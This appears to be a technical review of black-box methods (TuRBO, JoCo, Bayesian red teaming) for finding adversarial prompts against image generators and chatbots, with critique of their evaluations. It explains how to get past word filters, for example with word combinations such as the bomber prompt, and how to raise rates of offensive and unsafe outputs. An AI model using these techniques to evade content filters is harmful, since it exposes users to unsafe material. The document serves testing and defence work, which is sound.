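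Projection also discards information. *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to adjust the embeddings of an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, which raised a small model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 14.74% to 58.96%. Yet the best match for each adjusted embedding was still the original token, so turning the embeddings back into text would have restored the original instruction and lost the entire gain. (Hou and colleagues measured the match by inner product, not distance, but the two usually agree when the changes are this small.) An attacker who can only send text cannot use improvements of this kind.

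Flat regions are less of a problem for an attacker with gradients. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) uses the same projection, but computes the gradient at the projected prompt and applies it to the unprojected embeddings, so small moves add up until one changes a word. A black-box search in a flat region gets the same score again, plus noise.

### The image experiments

The experiments attacked Stable Diffusion v1.5 and judged its images with ResNet18, a small classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 ImageNet categories. Both optimisers started from 100 random points. They could try up to 5,000 prompts per target under the first two threat models and 10,000 under the third.

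TuRBO's surrogate was an approximate Gaussian process preceded by a small neural network that compressed the 3,072 numbers to 64. Maus and colleagues say they left TuRBO's trust-region settings at their defaults, which would have kept the region from ever shrinking. If that description is accurate, TuRBO's advantage over Square Attack came from the surrogate and not from narrowing the search. A follow-up, *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Lin and colleagues, 2023), compresses the model's outputs as well.

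They used two measures of success:

- **Most probable class.** The classifier rates the target as more probable than any other class for the images that the prompt produces.
- **Better than a plain prompt.** The optimised prompt has a lower loss than both the name of the class and "a picture of a" followed by the name.

A prompt can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the plain name works badly, a prompt can do better than the name even though another class still ranks first. The table gives the results for ordinary ImageNet classes.

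| Threat model | Classes | Most probable class: TuRBO | Most probable class: Square Attack | Better than plain: TuRBO | Better than plain: Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | 400 | 18.5% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Related words banned | 12 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Related words banned, with fixed text to override | At most 12 | 25.0% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

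The first row is a poor result for both optimisers. Maus and colleagues drew the 400 classes at random from those whose names are a single token, so the name itself was always available as a reasonable answer. TuRBO still failed to beat the plain prompts for 63% of the classes. It made the target the most probable class for 74 classes, while Square Attack did so for six. For 32 of TuRBO's 74, a plain prompt did at least as well.

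The second row looks better, although the task is harder, because the researchers picked its 12 classes at random from those the search had already solved with no words banned. The ban therefore lowered the success rate on these classes from 100% to 58.3%, or seven out of 12. With so few classes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 81%. If the search could solve only classes that TuRBO had solved without the ban, the same rate would mean success on about 11% of the original 400. The equivalent figure for the third task is about 5%.

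Choosing classes this way also favours TuRBO, because it had solved nearly all the classes in the pool. The fairer comparison is on the 400 random classes, where TuRBO succeeded about 12 times as often as Square Attack.

In the third task, the fixed text was "a picture of" a dog, a mountain or the ocean. Twelve classes and three phrases make at most 36 combinations, so a 25.0% success rate means at most nine successes. Maus and colleagues dropped the comparison with plain prompts in this task because a class name before "a picture of a dog" is no longer a strong baseline.

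They also tested broader categories, such as "wolf", which covers timber wolves, white wolves, red wolves and coyotes. Any of the narrower labels counts, so the search doesn't have to separate near-identical animals. "Dog" is one of these categories, so the mountain example comes from the easier group. Under the most-probable-class measure, TuRBO's success rates on the three tasks were 42.0%, 60.0% and 37.3%, and Square Attack's were 12.7%, 0% and 0%. However, the same table lists Square Attack as passing both tests at once for 10% of the categories in the second task, so either that figure or the 0% for that task must be wrong.

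### What the ban cost and what it missed

Scanning all 49,408 tokens for words to ban took almost ten times as many prompts as the 5,000 allowed for a search, and about 247,000 images if each token got the usual five. The reported budgets don't include this scan. Maus and colleagues say they studied only 32 classes in the harder tasks because of the resources the scan required. That reason is hard to follow, because the classifier gives a probability for every class for each image, so one scan would have been enough for all of them.

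The scan was needed to make the test meaningful, but an attacker facing a real word filter would not have to run one. A defender who wanted to block every related word might run one, but would still miss words that produce the target only when combined. For the target "lizard", the search found four tokens that together produced lizards. When the researchers tried each token alone, the classifier did not label any of the pictures a lizard.

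Some of the successful prompts may work through ordinary associations. The prefix that turned the ocean into aeroplanes includes an abbreviation for the Second World War, which appears in many captions of warplanes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a similar problem with attacks that edit image captions. If an edit introduces a new word, the generator may correctly draw what the new caption describes. Those experiments therefore forbade edits that create new dictionary words, a rule that a prefix made of real words would break. Even with such a prefix, though, a picture with no ocean in it is a wrong answer to a prompt that asks for the ocean.

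### The text experiment

The second target was Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The search put six tokens in front of an ordinary request, such as one to explain a feature of the programming language Python, and tried to raise the perplexity of the reply. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$, it is usually defined as

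$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Maus and colleagues took the probabilities from GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

Vicuna gave five replies to each prompt, of up to 50 tokens each. Each prompt's score was the average perplexity of these replies, excluding the highest and lowest, so one unusual reply could not make a prompt look good. The limit was again 5,000 prompts, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each request. The prefixes often raised perplexity about tenfold.

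Maus and colleagues describe the resulting replies as nonsensical or irrelevant, and some were. Vicuna listed gym exercises when asked to turn a set of commands into a sequence of actions, and cited nonexistent theorems when given a maths puzzle. But when the request was to correct an English sentence about people needing a safe environment, all three published replies were sound German versions of the sentence. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English text, so it assigns a high perplexity even to good German. Replying in the wrong language is still a failure, though a milder one than nonsense, and a high perplexity could indicate either.

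Another published reply consists almost entirely of the word "default", repeated dozens of times. This is an odd result of a search for high perplexity, because language models predict such repetition easily.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

The image experiments have a related weakness, because a search that rewards only the classifier's answer can succeed by fooling the classifier. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) aimed to fool a classifier deliberately. They used a sentence template that always named the same animal and let the search fill in details such as colour, posture, surroundings and weather. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best prompts and occasionally changes a word at random, searched for descriptions that made the image generator Midjourney produce pictures the classifier got wrong.

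ResNet101, a larger version of the classifier Maus and colleagues used in their search, mislabelled 84.7% of the pictures from optimised prompts, compared with 4.1% of those from plain prompts and 36.5% of those from randomly filled templates. The search also favoured pictures that a second model, CLIP, matched to the right animal, so many of the mislabelled pictures probably did show that animal.

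Maus and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because their attack had to produce one particular label out of 1,000, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. The examples of dogs and aeroplanes that Maus and colleagues published also suggest that many of their successes were real. But they measured success with the classifier alone, without a human check, so the number of false successes is unknown.

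A human check can be small. In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) added nonsense words to the end of a prompt to swap one object for another in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They counted an attack as successful if at least three of five images matched the new description. They compared several automated judges with the majority vote of three people who labelled 200 images. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, was right about whether an attack had worked 86% of the time, while CLIP, which measures how similar a picture is to a caption, was right 70% of the time.

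The attack by Shahgir and colleagues used gradients from the generator's text encoder and succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attempts. This rate is close to TuRBO's 25.0% on the third task, but the similarity means little because the generators, targets and judges all differed. The variation between targets is more informative, with attempts to turn a horse on a lake into a swan succeeding nine times out of ten and attempts to turn a swan into a horse failing all ten times. An average over a dozen classes and three fixed phrases could therefore change a great deal with different classes or phrases.

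### Newer generators

Some newer services rewrite the prompt before generating an image. DALL-E 3, for example, adds its own details to short prompts, so *MetaLogic* (2025) had to include an instruction to leave the text unchanged in order to test the model with exact wordings. A four-token prefix that works only in its exact form might stop working after such a rewrite. Maus and colleagues' search could in principle treat the rewriting as part of the black box, but their success rates don't show how well that would work.

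Another limit is that the method does not produce readable prompts, because nothing in the objective rewards prompts that make sense. MetaLogic looks for failures that ordinary users might meet. It uses 800 pairs of plain-language prompts that are logically equivalent but worded differently, and compares the pictures that DALL-E 3 and Flux.dev, another recent generator, produce for each pair. The team behind DebugML has also moved towards chatbot attacks that rely on the meaning of a prompt. Progress has been uneven among methods that still search for adversarial prompts by trial and error. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which proposes a newer search for Stable Diffusion, says that black-box attacks still struggle to reach high success rates in unrestricted settings.

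## What is gained by learning from the whole output?

The searches described so far reduce each batch of pictures or replies to one average score, then discard the batch itself. A black-box attacker always receives the whole output, so learning from it takes no extra queries. This idea is the basis of JoCo (joint composite latent space Bayesian optimisation), a follow-up method that Maus and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference. Its main advantage was speed, as it found good prompts for attacking generators sooner than TuRBO, although TuRBO sometimes caught up.

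### A score made in two steps

JoCo treats the objective as a composition of two functions:

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

Here $h$ is the generator, which turns a prompt $x$ into a picture or text, and $g$ is the scoring software. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation records only the score $f(x)$. Composite Bayesian optimisation, which Astudillo and Frazier introduced in 2019, also records the output $h(x)$ and models it. Its users call it a grey-box method because the optimiser has access to a step inside the objective. The attack is still black-box because the attacker sees nothing inside the generator.

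Suppose the output is a single number $h$, and the goal is to minimise the score $(h-3)^2$. Two inputs give outputs of 1 and 5, so both score 4. The scores alone give no reason to expect a score much below 4 halfway between the two inputs. An optimiser that also uses the outputs would predict an output near 3 there, and therefore a score near 0.

*Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (Ye, Goli and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on functions like this one, with six inputs and 45 evaluations. The table shows, with standard errors, how much smaller the final gap to the best possible score was with the composite version.

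| Score, as a function of the output $h$ | Reduction in the final gap |
|---|---|
| $h$ | 18.1% ± 29.2 |
| $h^3$ | 17.1% ± 21.1 |
| $h^2$ | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| $(h-3)^2$ | 99.6% ± 0.5 |
| $\cos h$ | 96.3% ± 4.1 |
| A cubic with three roots | 45.3% ± 16.4 |

In the first two rows, each score can come from only one output, so seeing the output adds no information, and the measured gains are within the noise. Ye and colleagues prove that the output also adds nothing when the score is affine (a weighted sum of the output's values plus a constant), if all those values are modelled as varying equally smoothly with the input. In image attacks, many outputs can give the same score and the score is not affine, because a non-linear classifier turns hundreds of thousands of numbers into one.

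The gain from learning from the whole output depends on where the attacker splits the objective. The classifier computes a probability for each of 1,000 classes, and an attacker could treat the logarithms of those probabilities as the output. For a simple target such as sports cars, $g$ would then be affine, because it would just select one of the logarithms. Under the proof's assumptions, the other 999 would add nothing. If the attacker instead treats the picture as the output, $g$ includes the classifier's whole calculation.

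The proof also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of generators. A non-linear score does not guarantee a gain either. Two of the eight design problems that Ye and colleagues tested had non-linear scores but showed almost no improvement.

### The four parts of JoCo

The original composite method fits a separate Gaussian process to every number in the output. JoCo samples three pictures for each prompt, each with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 451,584 numbers. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions for Image-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a study from materials science, describes modelling every pixel as impractical even for images of about 128 by 128. JoCo therefore compresses both ends of the problem. It has four parts:

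1. A neural network, the prompt encoder, turns the 3,072 numbers that represent a prompt into a shorter list.
2. A second network, the output encoder, turns the three pictures into 32 numbers.
3. A Gaussian process predicts those 32 numbers from the encoded prompt.
4. Another Gaussian process predicts the score from the 32 numbers.

For text, JoCo pads each reply to 100 tokens and averages the token embeddings. Three replies give 2,304 numbers, which the output encoder again reduces to 32.

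A single loss trains all four parts together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P_{\hat h}\left(E_Y(y_i)\mid E_X(x_i)\right) + \log P_{\hat g}\left(f(x_i)\mid E_Y(y_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a past prompt, $y_i$ its output and $f(x_i)$ its score. $E_X$ and $E_Y$ are the two encoders, and $P_{\hat h}$ and $P_{\hat g}$ are the probability densities that the two Gaussian processes give to the observed outcomes. The equation in the paper omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the predictions as bad as possible. The accompanying text correctly describes a sum of negative log likelihoods.

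The first term rewards an encoding of the output that can be predicted from the prompt. On its own, it would favour an encoder that turned every picture into the same 32 numbers, since those would be the easiest to predict. The second term prevents this, because identical encodings could not account for different scores. It also trains the encoder to keep information that helps predict the score. The shade of the sky has little bearing on whether the classifier will find a dog, so the encoder can drop it, whereas a method that compressed pictures in order to reconstruct them would have to keep it.

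The first tenth of the query budget goes on random prompts, and JoCo makes 30 training passes over their results. After that, it makes one pass over the 20 latest results at each step. To choose the next prompt, it combines a trust region with Thompson sampling in two stages:

1. It draws random candidates from TuRBO's box around the best input so far, and encodes them.
2. It draws one plausible set of encoded outputs for the candidates from the first Gaussian process.
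3. It draws a plausible score for each of those outputs from the second.
4. It queries the target with the candidate that has the highest score.

One draw reflects uncertainty about what picture a prompt will produce, and the other reflects uncertainty about how the classifier will score it. Only the last step uses a query.

### Results on nine tasks

Maus and colleagues tested JoCo on nine tasks and ran each method 40 times per task. Five tasks did not involve generators, and included planning a rover's route and modelling a chemical spill. The other four were attacks that used four tokens each. One was meant to make an open language model give uncivil replies. The other three were meant to make an image generator produce sports cars, dogs instead of a mountain, and aircraft instead of the ocean. As in the first experiments, the image attacks could not use any word that produced the target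 by itself.

The competing methods were TuRBO, random prompts, Bayesian optimisation without a trust region, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts the size and direction of its random changes. TuRBO is the most informative comparison because it used the same kind of surrogate as JoCo, including a neural network to compress the prompt, and the same Thompson sampling, but learned only from the scores.

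JoCo did best on all four generator tasks. On three of the other tasks, at least one competing method caught up given enough evaluations. JoCo's lead can also shrink, as it did on the dog task. In the published examples, JoCo's best prompt after 400 queries produced dogs, while TuRBO's contained the word "cougars" and produced cougars. After 1,000 queries, both methods had found prompts that produced dogs, but random search never found one.

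The budgets were 1,000 prompts for each image task and 2,000 for the text task. At three samples per prompt, that is 3,000 pictures or 6,000 replies, while the first experiments used up to 50,000 pictures per target. Those figures don't measure the gain in efficiency, because the first experiments covered many more targets and counted successes, whereas the JoCo charts show average rewards. The dogs on the mountain and the aircraft on the ocean were also already published successes of the earlier search, so the later tests used targets known to be reachable. The budgets again leave out the scan for words to ban, which in the first experiments took almost 50 times as many prompts as a JoCo image attack.

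The average results on aircraft are less impressive than the published pictures. The reward for this task is the log probability that the picture shows the target plus the log probability that it does not show the ocean. JoCo's mean reward was still below −3 after 1,000 prompts. If the ocean had disappeared completely, −3 would correspond to a target probability of about 5%, the level at which the first experiments banned a single word as too closely related to the target. But a few failed runs can sharply lower an average of logarithms, so many of the 40 runs may have done much better.

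The reward for the text task multiplied the outputs of two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for sensible text with an angry tone. The second was meant to rule out strings of repeated swear words. Maus and colleagues describe the first factor as a log probability, but log probabilities are never positive and the chart shows positive rewards, so they probably used the plain probability.

### Does JoCo search better because it predicts better?

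Maus and colleagues tested the surrogates directly by taking all the prompts from one search on each task, training on 80% of them and predicting the scores of the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error. A deep kernel uses a neural network to compress the input before applying a Gaussian process kernel.

| Task | JoCo | Gaussian process with deep kernel | Gaussian process without |
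|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.844 | 5.741 | 5.742 |
| Aircraft | 3.468 | 6.809 | 6.810 |
| Sports cars | 5.854 | 8.334 | 8.337 |
| Uncivil text | 0.0181 | 0.0183 | 0.0184 |

The image scores are logarithms of probabilities, so JoCo's error on dogs means its estimate of the probability is off by a factor of about 6. The ordinary Gaussian process is off by a factor of about 310.

An error that large suggests the ordinary models had learned almost nothing about which prompts were good. Adding a deep kernel made almost no difference on any of the image tasks, as we would expect if the models with and without it each predicted nearly the same score for every prompt. Maus and colleagues did not compare the models with one that always predicts the average score, so some of JoCo's advantage may come from estimating the average well, which would not help it choose between prompts.

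On the text task, JoCo's prediction error was only about 1% lower, yet it found much better prompts than its competitors, especially early in the search. Prediction error also barely differed on two of the non-generator tasks.

One explanation is that the error is averaged over every held-out prompt, while a search depends on a few good ones. If most four-token prompts score near zero, a model can have a low average error without identifying the best of the rare good prompts. Ranking those slightly better could speed up the search a lot and barely change the error. The timing of the test may also matter, because the models were trained on most of a finished search, but JoCo's lead on text was largest near the start, when all the models had far less data.

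Thompson sampling also depends on the surrogate's uncertainty, which this error does not measure. Two models with equally accurate predictions can explore very differently if one is overconfident. The comparison also comes from a single search per task with no error bars, so a difference of 0.0002 could be due to chance.

The way JoCo represents text may explain why the prediction itself improved so little. JoCo averages the embeddings of 100 tokens, which discards their order and gives each token only 1% of the weight. The output encoder could therefore receive almost the same input for a civil reply and a rude one on the same subject. JoCo learns from a rough summary of text outputs, whereas for pictures it starts from the pixels.

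### Which parts matter

Maus and colleagues also removed parts of JoCo one at a time. When they stopped updating the models after the initial training, results got much worse, most of all on the generator tasks. Training the prompt side and the output side separately hurt results on the dog task but made little difference on some others. They note that the two sides cannot be fully separated, because the first Gaussian process has to predict what the output encoder produces. Ignoring the uncertainty in either Gaussian process, or replacing Thompson sampling with expected improvement, could make the search worse.

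Many of the finer settings hardly mattered. On the text task, encoding the output as 8 numbers worked about as well as using 64. Training on the latest 10 results worked about as well as training on the latest 500.

Removing the trust region made results significantly worse on every task. However, Maus and colleagues again say they used TuRBO's default settings, under which the trust region could not have shrunk in any of the generator tasks. Unless the code used other settings, the region helped on these tasks by keeping the search near the best prompt so far, rather than by shrinking.

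Not all researchers support training everything together, either. In *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, Moss, Ober and Diethe argue that tying a surrogate closely to a generative model can harm performance, and they train the two separately. Their method searches for structured objects such as molecules, so it has to turn encodings back into valid objects. JoCo doesn't have to turn its 32 numbers back into a picture, so a task-specific encoding is less risky.

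### Two permitted words and a bomber

One successful aircraft prompt relied on two words that were not banned. By itself, "lancaster" made the generator produce pictures of towns, and "wwii" produced soldiers. Together they suggest the Avro Lancaster, a British bomber of the Second World War, and the generator drew military aircraft. JoCo found the combination from the pictures and their scores, without any information about aviation history.

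The dog prompt that JoCo found after 400 queries may have worked in a similar way. It contained "cavaliers", the name of a basketball team but also part of a spaniel breed's name.

As with the lizard prompt in the first experiments, a filter that checks words one at a time would miss this combination. Checking every pair is impractical because the generator's 49,408 tokens form about 1.2 billion pairs, which would take almost 40 years to test at one picture per second. Even then, the filter would miss combinations of three or four. Checking the finished picture avoids this problem because a bomber looks like a bomber whichever words produced it, but the check is then only as accurate as its image classifier.

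A tester should read the bomber result as mainly a weakness of the word list, because retraining the generator to remove the association would make it worse at drawing historical scenes.

### Later work

Research since JoCo has extended the idea of learning from outputs, but gives little evidence of how well it works for attacks on newer generators. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which uses Bayesian optimisation to attack language models, still fits its Gaussian process to the score alone. *BOReFT* (2026) searches over changes to a language model's internal activations, so it needs access that a black-box attacker lacks.

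Other methods let a person or a language model interpret the output. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a user sees several pictures per round, and their choices are used to steer the generator towards an image they have in mind. The user judges whole pictures, but the optimiser receives only the user's preferences among them.

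*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the outputs. Someone explains in ordinary language what they want, the language model uses this to judge which of two outputs is better, and a Gaussian process learns from the judgements. No part of the system has to predict the outputs themselves. In one test, the search adjusted four settings of a model that wrote news summaries. LILO matched the best conventional methods when those received the maximum amount of exact feedback, and improved faster when they received less. Another language model simulated the person in these experiments, so they don't show how well LILO would handle real human feedback. Across the main benchmark, which used numerical outcomes, LILO's lead was largest early on and then shrank, much as JoCo's did on some tasks.

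A red teamer could use this approach to look for failures that are easier to describe than to score. It would also avoid JoCo's crude averaging of text, but it would rely on the language model's judgement.

A company that tests a new system prompt (the standing instructions for a chatbot) on live users may have no outputs to learn from, only an overall figure such as the rate of safety incidents. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, designed a method for this case and tested it using accuracy on question sets as the single figure. A language model reads the past prompts and their scores, and proposes a few features that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format. Bayesian optimisation then searches over those features, and the language model writes prompts to match. With 30 prompts per search, the method equalled or beat each of four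 competitors in 78% to 85% of runs.

Lin and colleagues' surrogate also did significantly better than one that always predicts the average score. They avoided ordinary text embeddings because a surrogate with thousands of dimensions learns almost nothing from so few prompts. JoCo can train its own encoders on such large inputs partly because it has at least 1,000 prompts and a full set of outputs for each.

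## How can a tester find many different failures on a fixed budget?

TuRBO and JoCo each search for the prompt with the best score, which may be enough for an attacker but not for a tester. A thousand prompts that all use the word "cavaliers" to make a model generate a dog instead of a mountain would reveal only one kind of failure, and a search that keeps returning to its best prompt tends to produce this kind of repetition.

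Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, set a different goal. Their search tries to find as many failures as possible while limiting how alike they are:

$$\max_{T}\ |T^+| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = N_Q, \quad \text{Self-BLEU}(T^+) \le D$$

Here $T$ is the set of inputs the tester tries, $N_Q$ is the query budget, and $|T^+|$ is the number of those inputs that make the model fail. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the failures overlaps, and $D$ is the most overlap the tester will accept. A classifier scores each output from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 is a failure. An output that scores 0.1 therefore counts as much as one that scores 0.9, whereas an attacker would prefer the 0.9.

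### A pool, a surrogate and a penalty

Their method, Bayesian red teaming (BRT), starts from a large pool of ready-made sentences. Some pools came from collections of human conversations and others from language models, and for chatbots they ranged from about 63,000 sentences to a million. Because every candidate is already ordinary text, BRT has no need to turn embeddings back into words. It represents each sentence by a single embedding and fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. It then looks for the sentence $u$ with the highest value of

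$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g(u)$$

where $f(u)$ is the classifier's score for the model's reply, $g(u)$ is the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far with $u$ added, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that penalty.

The tester can calculate $g$ without a query because it depends only on the wording of the inputs. The Gaussian process therefore models only $f$, and the program subtracts the penalty from each prediction. This subtraction doesn't change the uncertainty. Suppose two sentences have predicted scores of 0.5 and 0.4, with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1. The second ranks higher, at 0.3 against 0.2, because it is less like the failures already on the list.

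BRT then ranks the candidates by a modified form of expected improvement. When it computes the best result so far, it treats every past failure as if it had scored exactly 0, so one extremely offensive reply doesn't raise the score that later candidates must beat.

A fixed $\lambda$ would be hard to choose in advance, so BRT adjusts it after every batch of ten queries. It multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.01 if the overlap among failures is above the limit $D$, and divides by 1.01 if the overlap is more than one point below $D$. A tenfold increase would take about 230 batches, or 2,300 queries, which is slow but well within a budget of 20,000. Lee and colleagues compared this rule with a range of fixed weights and found that it kept to the limit while finding about as many failures.

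### Editing the inputs

A search that only selects from a pool can use up the pool's failures. One of the pools held about 63,000 sentences from everyday conversations. Randomly chosen sentences produced failures 2.8% of the time, which implies about 1,800 failures in the whole pool. BRT found about 1,400 of them, or roughly 80%, with 20,000 queries, about a third of the number needed to test every sentence. A better selection method could not have found many more.

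The second version of BRT therefore edits the sentences, replacing up to three words in each. It uses two Gaussian processes:

1. The selector predicts, for each sentence in the pool, the best score that any edited version could reach. BRT uses it to choose which sentences to edit.
2. A language model proposes replacement words that suit the context and are the same part of speech.
3. The editor, the second Gaussian process, predicts the score of each edited sentence. BRT makes the most promising replacement, then repeats the step until it has made three.
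4. BRT sends only the finished sentence to the target model.

BRT can consider up to 2,400 single-word changes this way for one query. Editing raised the failure rate on the pool of everyday conversations from 7.0% to 41.3%.

### How many failures BRT found

The main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot that newer models have long surpassed. A reply counted as a failure if it was offensive. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that produced failures, using a pool of a million sentences written by the language model Bloom. For the last column, Lee and colleagues first removed the inputs that a classifier rated as offensive.

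| Method | All inputs | Offensive inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Most offensive inputs first | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 12.0% | 5.4% |
| BRT, selecting | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| BRT, editing | 41.2% | 15.6% |

The first column corresponds to between about 160 and about 8,240 failures. The BRT rows show versions that also gave the selector an offensiveness score for each input. Computing these scores takes a million runs of a lightweight classifier but no extra queries to the chatbot.

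The comparison favours the fine-tuned generator, a language model trained on inputs that had already caused failures, because it leaves out the queries used to collect those inputs. Collecting them required the chatbot's reply to every sentence in the pool, which took a million queries on top of the 20,000 in the table.

The last column is more relevant to an ordinary user, who could get an offensive reply without having been rude first. BRT's rate fell by more than half without the rude inputs, so in many of its other failures the model was probably returning the user's hostility.

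BRT's advantage was smaller where failures were common. On a pool of messages from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, random choice succeeded 25.2% of the time, and BRT's editing version reached 66.4%. Sending the most offensive messages first gave 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.5% from BRT's selecting version, so a tester choosing messages from such a pool could skip the Gaussian process and lose little.

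Lee and colleagues used the same provocative pool on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each. On the chatbot designed to act as a friend, random choice produced failures 10.7% of the time, the fine-tuned generator 30.5% and BRT with editing 64.2%. On the one instructed to be sarcastic, the rates were 35.5%, 57.4% and 82.8%. Selecting without editing reached 88.1% on the sarcastic chatbot when the selector had the offensiveness scores.

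The method also worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 5,000 queries and a pool of about 79,000 image descriptions, random choice produced failures 5.5% of the time, the fine-tuned generator 47.9% and BRT with editing 71.3%. An image counted as a failure if Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, which mainly detects sexual images, would have blocked it had the filter been on. The test therefore measured what Stable Diffusion tends to draw, and could not find unsafe images that the filter misses.

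To check whether BRT was exploiting the classifier's mistakes, Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 BlenderBot conversations per method. A majority of the judges confirmed 131 of the 224 failures that the classifier had flagged for BRT (58.5%), and 25 of the 89 it had flagged for the fine-tuned generator (28.1%). Including failures that the classifier had missed, the judges found 186 in BRT's sample and 48 in the generator's, so BRT's lead did not come only from the classifier's mistakes.

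### What a diversity score misses

BLEU, which researchers first used to grade machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a text also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a collection against all the others and averages the results, so a lower score means less repetition. Lee and colleagues counted single words and pairs of words. They scored 100 random samples of 100 failures each and averaged the results, because larger collections contain more chance matches.

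Self-BLEU can expose obvious repetition. In the image experiment, it was 71 for the fine-tuned generator's failures and 52 for BRT's, so the generator's 47.9% included a lot of repetition. BRT's lower scores are less impressive than they look, because in the chatbot tests Lee and colleagues usually set the limit $D$ just below the best score among the competing methods. BRT was built to beat that score, although on the Bloom pool it did so by more than three points.

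Differently worded questions can reveal the same fault, however. Suppose a chatbot is rude whenever someone mentions a wedding. A hundred differently worded questions about weddings would get a good Self-BLEU score but reveal only one fault. Similar questions can also reveal different faults. "What do you think of my boss?" and "What do you think of my religion?" share most of their words but could expose separate faults.

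*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls these two properties diversity of form and diversity of content. To separate them, the study had people write sets of replies that made either similar or different points, and encouraged them to vary their wording in both cases. A measure of content should distinguish the two kinds of set. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found measures of content more reliable than measures of form such as Self-BLEU, and found little agreement between the two. It also warns that a random collection of sentences can look diverse by either standard, so a diversity score means little unless the texts are known to be good. A tester therefore needs to confirm the failures before measuring their variety.

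Comparing sentence embeddings comes closer to comparing meanings than Self-BLEU does, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks with distant embeddings may not differ in style or risk category. Researchers still use Self-BLEU. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, uses a version based on single words as its main diversity score, to match earlier work.

The alternative is to sort confirmed failures into categories and measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests AI agents for obedience to instructions hidden in emails and other material, sorts failures by the harm done, the method used and the place where the instruction was hidden. One of its measures is the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories:

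$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of failures in category $k$. For 100 failures spread evenly over five categories, the index is 0.80. If 96 of them fall in one category and one in each of the others, it is 0.08, however varied the wording.

A single index can't measure everything a tester needs to know. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) works within a fixed query budget and reports several measures separately, including how quickly the search finds distinct, confirmed failures, how many of six threat categories those failures cover, whether each failure recurs in independent trials, and how far it is from known attacks.

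A list of categories can also miss harms that its writer did not think of. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concludes that the instructions limit which harms a test can reveal. In its 22,500 simulated attacks, which varied only the instructions and the target model, instructions that named a harm either very broadly or very precisely led to more successes than those in between. Instructions that defined the harm explicitly led to fewer. Two testers with the same program and budget could therefore report different coverage if they worded the task differently.

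### Testing image generators for ordinary users

Removing offensive inputs from BRT's pool tested what might happen to a person who means no harm. Work on image generators has made this a separate goal. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to prioritise it over deliberate attacks. Harmless prompts are harder for a filter to catch, and most users mean no harm, so any of them could receive a disturbing picture by accident. Google had already recruited members of the public to write such prompts, but Li, Chen and colleagues considered this expensive and potentially distressing for them. Their automated version starts from a request for a picture of a cat. One model suggests a change based on each picture, and another rewrites the prompt. *ART* reports success rates of 56% to 63% on three open image generators.

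*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, from September 2026, has the same aim and a stated budget. GPT-4o wrote 30 safe starting prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, and the search revised them over 20 rounds, with three images per prompt in each round. That comes to about 6,600 prompts and 19,800 images for each target. Equal numbers of starting prompts spread the effort over the categories, though the failures may still cluster in a few. The search's objective is to maximise the total number of successes over all rounds. It favours words that have worked before, but less each time they recur, so that it doesn't settle on one pattern.

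To succeed, a prompt must pass a text moderation tool and produce at least one image that a judge considers harmful. The three automated judges were Gemma, a small general-purpose model; LLaVA Guard, an image safety classifier; and SafeSearch, Google's commercial image-screening service. Three people also judged 220 prompt-image pairs for each target. The two "Safe" models have had extra safety training.

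| Target | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
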